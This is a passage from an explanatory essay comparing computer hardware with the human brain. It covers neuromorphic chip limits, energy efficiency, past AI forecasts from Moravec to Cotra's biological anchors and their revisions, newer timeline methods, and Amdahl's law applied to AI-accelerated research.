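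| Darwin Monkey (960 chips) | over 2 billion | over 100 billion | about 50 | 2,000 watts |
| Human brain | 86 billion | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 1,000 to 10,000 | 20 watts |

Zhejiang University's Darwin Monkey has 2 billion neurons, about a third of a macaque's roughly 6 billion, though the university describes the count as close to a macaque's. Its synapse total, reported in insideHPC's *Chinese Researchers Unveil ‘Brain-Like’ Computer with 2 Billion Pulsed Neurons* (2025), is even further from a macaque's, at around 50 per neuron. The university has run a version of a DeepSeek language model on the machine, along with simulations of worm, fish, mouse and macaque brains. Reaching 10¹⁴ synapses would take about a thousand Darwin Monkeys or 780 Hala Points, and either set would use about 2 megawatts.

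SpiNNaker, a machine from the University of Manchester, runs neurons as programs on a million small processor cores, so the number of synapses it can simulate depends on its memory and how the programs use that memory. Cutress says it can simulate a billion neurons using 100 kilowatts. Its successor, SpiNNaker2, has about 150 cores on each chip instead of 18.

The number of synapses per chip has not grown since 2014, mostly because the chips became smaller. TrueNorth covers 4.3 square centimetres, according to Electronics360, and Loihi 2 only 0.31. Synapses per square millimetre rose from about 0.6 million to 3.6 million in seven years, doubling every 2.7 years. If Intel had made Loihi 2 as large as a Rubin die, it would have held about 2.9 billion synapses. At that rate, growing from there to 10¹⁴ synapses would take 15.1 doublings, or 41 years, from 2021 until 2062. That date is near the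 late end of the range for a Rubin package, but the estimate is based on only two chips.

### What could break the trend

The first obstacle is area. The machines that print circuits onto silicon can expose at most about 858 square millimetres at a time, and HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* puts each Rubin die at around 800. Dies can hardly grow, so the transistors would have to shrink. Dividing 800 square millimetres among 168 billion transistors gives each one a square about 69 nanometres wide. With 2.1 × 10¹⁵ transistors, the square would be 0.6 nanometres wide, about the width of the repeating unit of a silicon crystal (0.54 nanometres), so shrinking transistors alone can't fit that many on a flat die.

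Manufacturers can join more dies in a package, but it isn't clear how quickly. HWCooling mentions reports that Nvidia cancelled a planned package with four large dies because of technical problems, but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia demonstrates Rubin Ultra tray, the world's first AI GPU* describes a four-die package due in 2027. Wafer-scale chips also can't get any larger in area. AnandTech's *Cerebras Unveils Wafer Scale Engine Two (WSE2)* lists the same area for the first two generations, 46,225 square millimetres, with 1.2 trillion transistors in 2019 and 2.6 trillion in 2021. The count reached 4 trillion in 2024 and was the same in 2026.

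The remaining option is stacking. Flash memory already has more than 200 layers of cells, and TweakTown's *NVIDIA updates roadmap, with new details on its next-gen GPU 'Feynman'* (2026) reports that Nvidia plans 3D stacking for 2028. But unlike memory cells, which are mostly idle, stacked arithmetic circuits heat one another, and the heat can only leave through the surface.

Heat is already a limit. Cerebras made the WSE-3 Turbo twice as fast as the WSE-3 by doubling its clock rate, and *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* (Xie, Shan and Chu, 2026) attributes the gain partly to higher power. Cerebras hasn't published the chip's power use, but ServeTheHome infers about 54 kilowatts, or 117 watts per square centimetre. A chip with 10¹⁴ synapses at TrueNorth's power per synapse would use 25 kilowatts, or about 3,000 watts per square centimetre on a die the size of Rubin's. Smaller transistors would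 need less power, but lower voltages no longer save as much as they once did.

Memory cells have also nearly stopped shrinking. In fast on-chip memory (SRAM), the six transistors that hold each bit have to be closely matched, which is difficult at very small sizes. Cerebras's wafer-sized WSE-3 chip has 54% more transistors than the WSE-2 but only 10% more SRAM, 44 gigabytes instead of 40. In TSMC's 5-nanometre process, each bit takes up about 0.021 square micrometres, so the cells for 100 terabytes would cover about 17 square metres.

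The alternative is DRAM, which needs only one transistor per bit and usually sits on separate dies. Its capacity per package has grown more slowly than processing power. Nvidia's packages went from 192 to 288 gigabytes within the Blackwell generation, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Vera Rubin NVL576 AI server* (2025), and Rubin stayed at 288. From the B200 to Rubin, the processing rate on 8-bit numbers rose 3.9-fold. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026) gives a fivefold increase on 4-bit numbers, but Nvidia's 4-bit figure for Rubin assumes that the processor can skip many zeros. The gap is much smaller at AMD, where memory grew 1.5-fold and transistor count 1.7-fold in the latest generation.

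Memory may catch up somewhat. The four-die Rubin Ultra is supposed to have 1 terabyte, which is still only a hundredth of the memory needed. A rack of 144 such packages would pass 100 terabytes in 2027. DatacenterDynamics puts the rack's planned power at 600 kilowatts. According to ServeTheHome's *Cerebras Talks Going Rack-Scale with Their WSEs at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), Cerebras plans to stack DRAM on its wafers, but mainly to free space for more arithmetic.

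### Whether the brain is more efficient

The brain runs on about 20 watts, and many engineers regard this as its clearest remaining advantage. Aysha Asif Riaz, a researcher at University College London, argues in *Neuromorphic computing rethinks how computing should work* (Mapping Ignorance, 2026) that the brain spends energy only where signals arrive, while an ordinary computer uses much of its energy to move data between memory and processor.

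In 2012 the computer scientist Dharmendra Modha simulated more than 500 billion simple neurons on a supercomputer, about 1,500 times slower than real time. *Building a Silicon Brain* (Ravindran, 2019) reports Modha's estimate that running the simulation in real time would have taken 12 gigawatts. That is 600 million times the power a human brain uses, for about six times as many neurons.

The comparison is much closer for arithmetic. Nvidia's design for a 100-megawatt data centre has 40,000 Rubin packages and a peak of 7 × 10²⁰ operations per second on 8-bit numbers, or 7 × 10¹² per joule, including the power for cooling and all other equipment. A brain that does 10¹⁵ operations per second on 20 watts gets 5 × 10¹³ per joule, about seven times as many. But the figure for the brain is uncertain enough to reverse the result. At 10¹³ operations per second, Rubin would be 14 times as efficient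 as the brain, while at 10¹⁷ the brain would be 700 times as efficient as Rubin.

The machine probably uses less energy than the brain to write text. An expert typist produces about 2.7 tokens per second, so a 20-watt brain uses 7.4 joules per token. A model with 49 billion active parameters needs about 10¹¹ operations per token. Assuming 10% utilisation, that takes 0.14 joules on Nvidia's figures, about a fiftieth as much. The advantage disappears if the model writes 50 tokens of reasoning for every token of its answer. The brain's 7.4 joules also cover seeing, hearing and balance, but exclude the rest of the body, which uses several times as much energy as the brain.

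Training such a model needs 3 × 10²⁴ operations, which would take about 400 megawatt-hours at 30% utilisation. A brain uses about 5 megawatt-hours in 30 years, so it learns more efficiently. But a developer can copy a trained model to any number of machines, while every person has to learn from the beginning, so the machine may still use less energy per user.

Neuromorphic chips do not automatically save energy either. TrueNorth performs 46 billion synaptic operations per joule, according to IBM (2014), or 22 picojoules per operation (a picojoule is 10⁻¹² joules). Hala Point uses about 7 picojoules per operation, based on 380 trillion operations per second at 2,600 watts. Rubin uses 0.14 picojoules per operation at its peak, but peak rates are hard to reach with scattered spikes. At the 1.1% utilisation of the Shenzhen simulation, it would use about 13. Neuromorphic chips therefore make most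 sense for work in which few neurons are active at once, while conventional processors are hard to beat on the dense multiplications of a language model.

### How earlier dates turned out

Masayoshi Son, the head of Japan's SoftBank, chose the easiest threshold. In SoftBank's 30-year vision of 2010, he predicted that by 2018 one chip would have more transistors than the brain has cells, which he put at 30 billion. The largest graphics die on sale in 2018, Nvidia's V100, had 21 billion transistors, and its successor had 54 billion in 2020. Among graphics processors, his date was therefore about two years too early by his own cell count. Using a count of 86 billion neurons, it was five years too early, going by the M3 Max.

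Moravec predicted in 1998 that cheap machines would match the brain's 100 million MIPS in the 2020s. Grace converts that figure to 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, a rate that Nvidia's RTX 3080, a graphics card released in September 2020 for $699, reaches on 32-bit numbers. His date holds only if a graphics card's arithmetic counts as instructions, since the fastest desktop processors of that year managed a few million MIPS. The prediction also fails on memory, because Moravec thought matching the brain would take 100 million megabytes and the card has 10,000.

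In a 2009 article for Scientific American, Moravec wrote that computers would need another 20 or 30 years to close the gap, which moved his forecast to between 2029 and 2039. His original forecast was more accurate by the graphics-card measure.

In 2005 Kurzweil set a higher target of 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He expected supercomputers to reach it by about 2013, and Japan's K computer did in 2011. He also expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by around 2020, but it did not. The RTX 3080 was about 300 times too slow when calculating with 32-bit numbers. Even the RTX 5090 of 2025, which cost $2,000, reaches only about 3.4 × 10¹⁵ in its most favourable 4-bit format. Moravec and Kurzweil both expected cheap hardware to match the brain at around the same time, but Kurzweil's figure for the brain was a hundred times higher, so the same graphics card meets Moravec's target and misses Kurzweil's.

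## What the comparison has meant for AI forecasts

Forecasters have drawn two conclusions from comparing computers with brains. The first is that machines should match people at about the time their hardware matches the brain. The second is that if a later machine could think as well as a scientist but a million times faster, it would do a century of thinking in about an hour.

### Hardware as a clock for AI

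Moravec based his 1998 forecast on the claim that AI programs had improved about as fast as researchers got faster computers. His best evidence came from his own field, robot vision. At 1 MIPS, programs could track a white line. At 10 MIPS they could follow a complicated grey patch, at 100 a road, and 1,000 seemed enough for a coarse three-dimensional picture of a room. Finding objects in a cluttered bin took programs about an hour at 10 MIPS, so he estimated that the task would need 10,000 MIPS, which would cut the time to a few seconds.

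He admitted that he had no examples beyond that point. His target for the whole brain, 100 million MIPS, was 10,000 times higher. It is also unclear from the claim whether faster hardware produced the better programs or only made it possible to run them.

Moravec's date depended on price as well as speed. He expected supercomputers to be powerful enough within a decade, but saw no reason to use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when millions of people were available. Human-like machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s.

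The economics turned out differently, because a company can train a program once and then sell it to millions of users. Moravec anticipated this when he described factory computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own processor, that would do the training and copy the results into every robot. But his date is for a cheap machine that could run the program, and it does not account for the computing needed to train it. He was more accurate about the decade than about the reasons, since capable AI arrived in the 2020s but in data centres rather than in $1,000 robots.

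### Biological anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to account for the computation needed to train "transformative AI", which would raise the world's economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, says her framework treats computing power as a key bottleneck to progress.

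Nobody knew how much training such a system would need, so Cotra used six quantities from biology as starting points, or anchors:

| Anchor | Assumption | Median training FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime | training takes about as much computation as a brain does while growing up, with a large margin | 10²⁷ |
| Neural network, short horizon | a network on the scale of a brain, which learns from tasks lasting seconds or minutes | about 10³¹ |
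| Neural network, medium horizon | the same network, with longer tasks | in between |
| Neural network, long horizon | the same network, with tasks lasting up to years | about 10³⁸ |
| Genome | a network as fast as a brain, but with only as many parameters as the genome has bytes | about 10³³ |
| Evolution | training takes as much computation as all animal brains have done since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ |

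She gave most weight to the three neural-network anchors. For these and the genome anchor, her formula is

training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *D*

*F* is the number of operations the model does per second of experience. *H* is the horizon, the number of seconds the model must act before it can learn whether it did well. *D* is the number of trials of that length it needs.

The brain enters through *F*. Cotra took the middle estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and multiplied it by ten, on the view that human designs would be somewhat less efficient than evolution's. Networks of her day suggested about one parameter for every 30 operations per second, which gives 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. A model of that size would need about 22 trillion trials. With a horizon of 30 seconds, the total is

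10¹⁶ × 30 × 2.2 × 10¹³ ≈ 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP

With a horizon of one year, it is a million times as much. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. A customer-service program can learn from calls that last minutes, but she thought a model might need far longer trials to learn to master new skills quickly, an ability that evolution had selected for over whole lifetimes.

The genome anchor uses the same formula with 750 million parameters. The model then needs only about 700 million trials, but each lasts around five years, so training takes roughly 10³³ operations in total. Cotra doubted that researchers could design such a compact network any time soon, because each parameter would have to take part in millions of operations per second, compared with at most about a thousand in a normal design.

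She then estimated how fast computing would get cheaper, how much companies would spend and how quickly algorithms would improve, and used these estimates to work out when somebody could afford the training. According to the blogger Scott Alexander's summary in *Biological Anchors* (2022), this gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

### A lifetime of computation

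The lifetime anchor is the simplest to check against real models. A person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to reach full productivity, so

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

Epoch estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, a 2025 model. That is about 500 times the computation a human brain does in a lifetime, if a lifetime is taken as 10²⁴ FLOP. A data centre with 100,000 B200 packages, running at 30% of its peak 8-bit speed, could do one lifetime's computation in about two hours.

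Grok 4 can't do everything an adult can, so a lifetime's worth of operations is not enough with current methods. Cotra never claimed it was, and she set her median for this anchor 1,000 times higher, at 10²⁷ operations, partly because models already needed far more experience than people. By her count, GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had read about 100 lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, had practised for 10,000 lifetimes. Grok 4's training used half as many operations as her adjusted figure, so its limitations don't refute that version of the anchor.

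The ratio of 500 also depends on the brain estimate. If the brain runs at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, training Grok 4 took only five lifetimes of brain computation, and at 10¹³ it took 50,000. The ratio does not measure how much better people are at learning, because the lifetime figure leaves out what evolution built into the genome, and Grok 4 was trained on more subjects than any person could study.

Cotra was sceptical of this anchor because it implied a large chance that $30 million to $1 billion was already enough to train transformative AI. Many companies could have afforded that, but none had done it. The argument is weaker now than it was in 2020, because companies have since spent sums of that size and got very useful models, though none has raised annual world economic growth to 30%.

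### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the risks of AI, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). In his account, the date AGI arrives depends on how much computing is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing a mind takes at that level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the available computing. As knowledge grows, the amount needed falls, so the available computing must eventually be enough, but forecasters can't work out when by studying the brain.

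He mainly argues that brains and AI systems use computation in different ways. The brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He sees no better reason to expect it when a computer matches the brain's operations per second. People can see that the energy prediction is absurd because they know how differently cells and chips use energy, but they don't know how the brain uses its computation.

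He also argued that a well-designed machine should need less computing power than the brain. A processor that does a thousand steps in sequence can imitate a thousand steps done in parallel, but a parallel machine can't always imitate sequential ones. A fast serial machine therefore has options that the brain lacks.

The energy analogy goes a little too far. Extra watts do nothing for a program by themselves, while extra computation has improved language models quite predictably, so a forecaster has good reason to track computation. But the objection still counts strongly against using the brain to decide how much computation is enough, because playing chess at Deep Blue's level once took a supercomputer and later took only a phone, while the brain stayed the same.

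Cotra's report had already answered part of this objection. She estimated when one expensive route to transformative AI would become affordable, and by then somebody should have taken either that route or a cheaper one. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, made this the main defence in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He interpreted the method's result as a rough latest date rather than a prediction of the exact year.

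Yudkowsky replied that this assumes the expensive route works at all. He suspected that a scaled-up GPT model would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, perhaps at about the level expected of a GPT-4. Karnofsky thought something close to existing designs would probably work, given enough computing and decades of further ideas. Karnofsky's view looks better so far, since models have kept improving well past GPT-4, although newer ones are also trained extensively in step-by-step reasoning.

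However, treating the result as a latest date makes it less useful. A forecast of "by about 2052" would still be correct if AI arrived in 2028, so it gives little help to anyone who has to plan for 2028. Cotra herself thought the considerations on each side roughly balanced, and treated her dates as a central estimate rather than a latest date.

### Why the date moved

*Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) put the chance of transformative AI at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. Cotra's median had moved from 2050 to 2040 in two years.

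Her main reason had little to do with the brain. She had previously assumed that AI would have to do nearly all remote work, especially science, before it transformed the economy. She now thought automating most AI research might be enough, since the resulting systems could then automate the rest. Researchers could also probably train models to do that research with short horizons, which made the anchors that required the most computation less relevant.

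In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that developers had been training models that were too large on too little text. A smaller model trained on more text did better for the same computation. Although this finding showed how to use computation more efficiently, it gave Cotra a reason to forecast later dates. She had fixed the size of her model by reference to the brain, and a model of that size now seemed to need more data. At the commonly quoted 20 tokens per parameter, 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters need 6 × 10¹⁵ tokens, about 270 times her earlier figure.

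A reader objected that learning how to train models more efficiently can hardly delay AI. Another pointed out that a brain can't easily get more data, since that would take a longer life or faster senses, so evolution may have made brains larger than they would be if experience were easier to get. An engineer with plenty of text could then build a system much smaller than a brain. Both objections seem right as far as they go, although good text is also limited.

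The largest error in the 2020 report was in its estimate of algorithmic progress. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026), Cotra assumed that algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200%. Her main source was a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, or 68% progress a year. She lowered this figure because she thought narrow tasks with clear scores probably improve unusually fast. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

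Including hardware and spending, Alexander puts the expected growth in effective computing at 3.6-fold a year and the actual growth at 10.7-fold. He describes the distance to be covered as about twelve powers of ten. From 2020, that takes

12 / log₁₀(3.6) ≈ 22 years, or 12 / log₁₀(10.7) ≈ 12 years

which gives 2042 and 2032. Fuller models come out close to this. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version that allowed for AI speeding up its own development, with a median of 2043. When John Crox put Epoch's newer growth figures into Davidson's model in 2025, it gave 2030.

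By the same arithmetic, even a large error in the brain estimate changes the forecast date less than a wrong guess about algorithms does. Cotra estimates that a model that does ten times as many operations per second needs about 100 times as much computation to train, because it also has more parameters and so needs more data. If the estimate for the brain is wrong by a factor of 100, the training requirement is wrong by a factor of 10,000. That moves the date by about four years at 10.7-fold growth a year, or about seven at 3.6-fold.

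Alexander takes the corrected date of 2030 as a sign that the method was basically sound. That is too generous, because somebody who knows which date is now popular can usually find a parameter that produces it. Estimates of algorithmic progress still run from about 2-fold to 6-fold a year, and that range alone moves the simple calculation's date from 2034 to 2029. All these dates assume that growth continues at the same rate for a decade, but spending on chips can't keep tripling forever.

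### What forecasters use in 2026

Newer forecasts mostly start from what AI systems already do and hardly mention the brain. One common approach extrapolates METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Alexander reports that the AI Futures team, a forecasting group, guesses that AI could seriously speed up its own development once its horizon is between a few weeks and a few months.

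If the threshold is 120 to 500 working hours, a model starting from 16 hours, METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, would need three to five more doublings. If the horizon doubles every four to seven months, it would reach the threshold in one to three years, between 2027 and 2029. A model starting from the 16 minutes that Naam estimates for 80% success on real tasks at OpenAI would need nine to eleven doublings and reach the threshold between 2029 and 2032. Forecasters using this method have to decide which tasks count and how reliably a model must complete them, instead of guessing how much computation the brain does.

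Another approach measures how much AI speeds up research, and a third tracks revenue, which has the advantage that customers pay only for what they find useful. If AI companies together earned $100 billion a year and tripled it annually, they would reach about $24 trillion in five years, around a fifth of what the world economy now produces. Few people would accept that extrapolation as it stands. Revenue can also understate progress if competition pushes prices down while the systems get better, or overstate it if customers pay for products that turn out not to help them.

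| Forecast | Based on | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moravec, 1998 | cheap hardware that matches the brain | 2020s |
| Cotra, 2020 | training computation, from six anchors | 2052 (median) |
| Cotra, 2022 | the same, with an easier target and shorter horizons | 2040 (median) |
| Davidson, 2023 | the same, with AI speeding up its own development | 2043 (median) |
| Crox, 2025 | Davidson's model with newer growth rates | 2030 |
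| Range of views in 2026, according to Alexander | mixed | late 2020s to 2040s |

These forecasts concern different events, since Moravec predicted when the hardware would be available and Cotra predicted when an economic transformation would occur. Alexander's range reflects the views of people who follow this debate closely. He says later dates come mainly from those who expect current methods to fail, but broader surveys of experts also tend to give later dates.

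### Speed superintelligence and copying

The second conclusion concerns what happens after the point where the forecasts end. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defined a speed superintelligence as a system that can do everything a human mind can do, only much faster. His example is a copy of a brain that runs 10,000 times as fast as the original and could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At that speed, a thesis that takes a person four years would take about three and a half hours.

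Bostrom supported the idea partly with the speed gap between neurons and transistors. But existing AI systems are not copies of brains, and their measured speed advantage over humans is far smaller, at about 8.5 times on office tasks and "several times" on METR's software tasks. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei gave a forecast closer to these measurements. He expected powerful AI to take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, with millions of copies running at once.

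The ability to copy a trained model may be the larger advantage. A network link that carries 100 gigabits per second can transfer DeepSeek-V3.2's 671 gigabytes of parameters in under a minute. At the 39 bits per second estimated for human speech, the same transfer would take more than 4,000 years. This comparison overstates the machine's advantage, because people can teach each other something useful with far fewer bits, but a teacher cannot copy a complete skill directly to a student.

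Copies of an AI model can't easily share what they learn. Most models' parameters stay fixed in use, so if a thousand copies each discover something, a developer has to train the next model on their separate notes before every copy starts with that knowledge. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so they are less useful for checking each other's work than a thousand different people would be.

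Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, projects hundreds of millions of AI systems with traits such as stable goals and a personality by the early 2030s, and possibly billions by 2050. He expects companions and assistants to be the most numerous kind, and thinks demand will limit the total more than computing power will. This may not hold for AI systems that do research, because they need computers for their experiments as well as for themselves.

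### Amdahl's law

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, argued in 1967 that the part of a job that doesn't get faster soon determines how long the whole job takes. If a share *p* of the work runs *s* times as fast and the rest is unchanged, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

In a 100-day research project, people might spend 80 days reading, writing code and analysing results, and 20 days waiting for experiments. If AI does the 80 days of work 50 times as fast, that part takes 1.6 days, but the experiments still take 20. The whole project then takes 21.6 days, so it is only about 4.6 times as fast.

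| Share of the work that gets faster | 10 times as fast | 50 times | 100 times | a million times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 14.5 | 16.8 | 20.0 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 33.6 | 50.3 | 100.0 |

If AI speeds up 80% of research work and the rest takes as long as before, research goes about five times as fast, whether the AI is 50 times as fast as a person or a million times. Raising the share to 95% roughly triples that, even at 50 times the speed. Forecasters estimating how fast research could go should therefore spend less time on transistor speeds and more on finding out what researchers wait for.

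Amodei's own prediction fits this pattern. He suggested that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, which is a tenfold speed-up. If AI works at 100 times human speed, about 91% of the work has to be done at that speed. If AI works at 10 times human speed, all of the work has to be, including the experiments, but faster AI doesn't make cells divide faster.

The same problem affects Cotra's argument about automating AI research. In her simplified example, automated developers speed up progress tenfold, so ten years of work takes one. A reader of her update replied that researchers' time is often not what limits AI research, because many recent advances had combined fairly simple techniques with a lot of computing. If 80% of the ten years is work that can be done ten times as fast and the rest is spent waiting for computers, the total falls to 2.8 years.

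Amdahl's law applies to a fixed mix of work, and researchers would probably change theirs. If thinking became much faster than experiments, a laboratory would plan each experiment more carefully, run fewer of them, and perhaps find ways to shorten them. But faster researchers would also produce more ideas to test, and the queue would grow if they all needed the same computers. It is hard to say in advance which effect would be larger, and the answer could differ between AI research, where many experiments are small, and drug trials, where patients have to be followed for years. Even a 4.6-fold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into about 26 months.

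### How much AI has sped up research so far

The measurements from 2026 are well below that. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, their main estimate of AI's effect on output was a gain of 1.46 times. Turning the formula around gives the share of the job that must have become faster:

*p* = (1 − 1/1.46) / (1 − 1/*s*)

If AI did that share 8.5 times as fast, *p* is about 36%. This is a rough inference, because the 8.5 comes from a study of different work, but 36% is a believable share of a developer's time to spend writing code.

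OpenAI's figures are for research itself, but they measure how often its agents succeed rather than how much faster the research goes. The speedup also depends on what researchers do with the time they save.

Anthropic reported in 2026 that it had found no sustained doubling in the overall pace of its AI research. By Amdahl's law, that is compatible with large changes inside the company, because even if AI did half of the work infinitely fast, the whole would only just reach twice its former speed. If accurate, the finding does rule out that AI was already doing 80% of the research 50 times as fast. A company's account of its own progress needs outside checking, and models have been improving so quickly that a measurement can be out of date within months.
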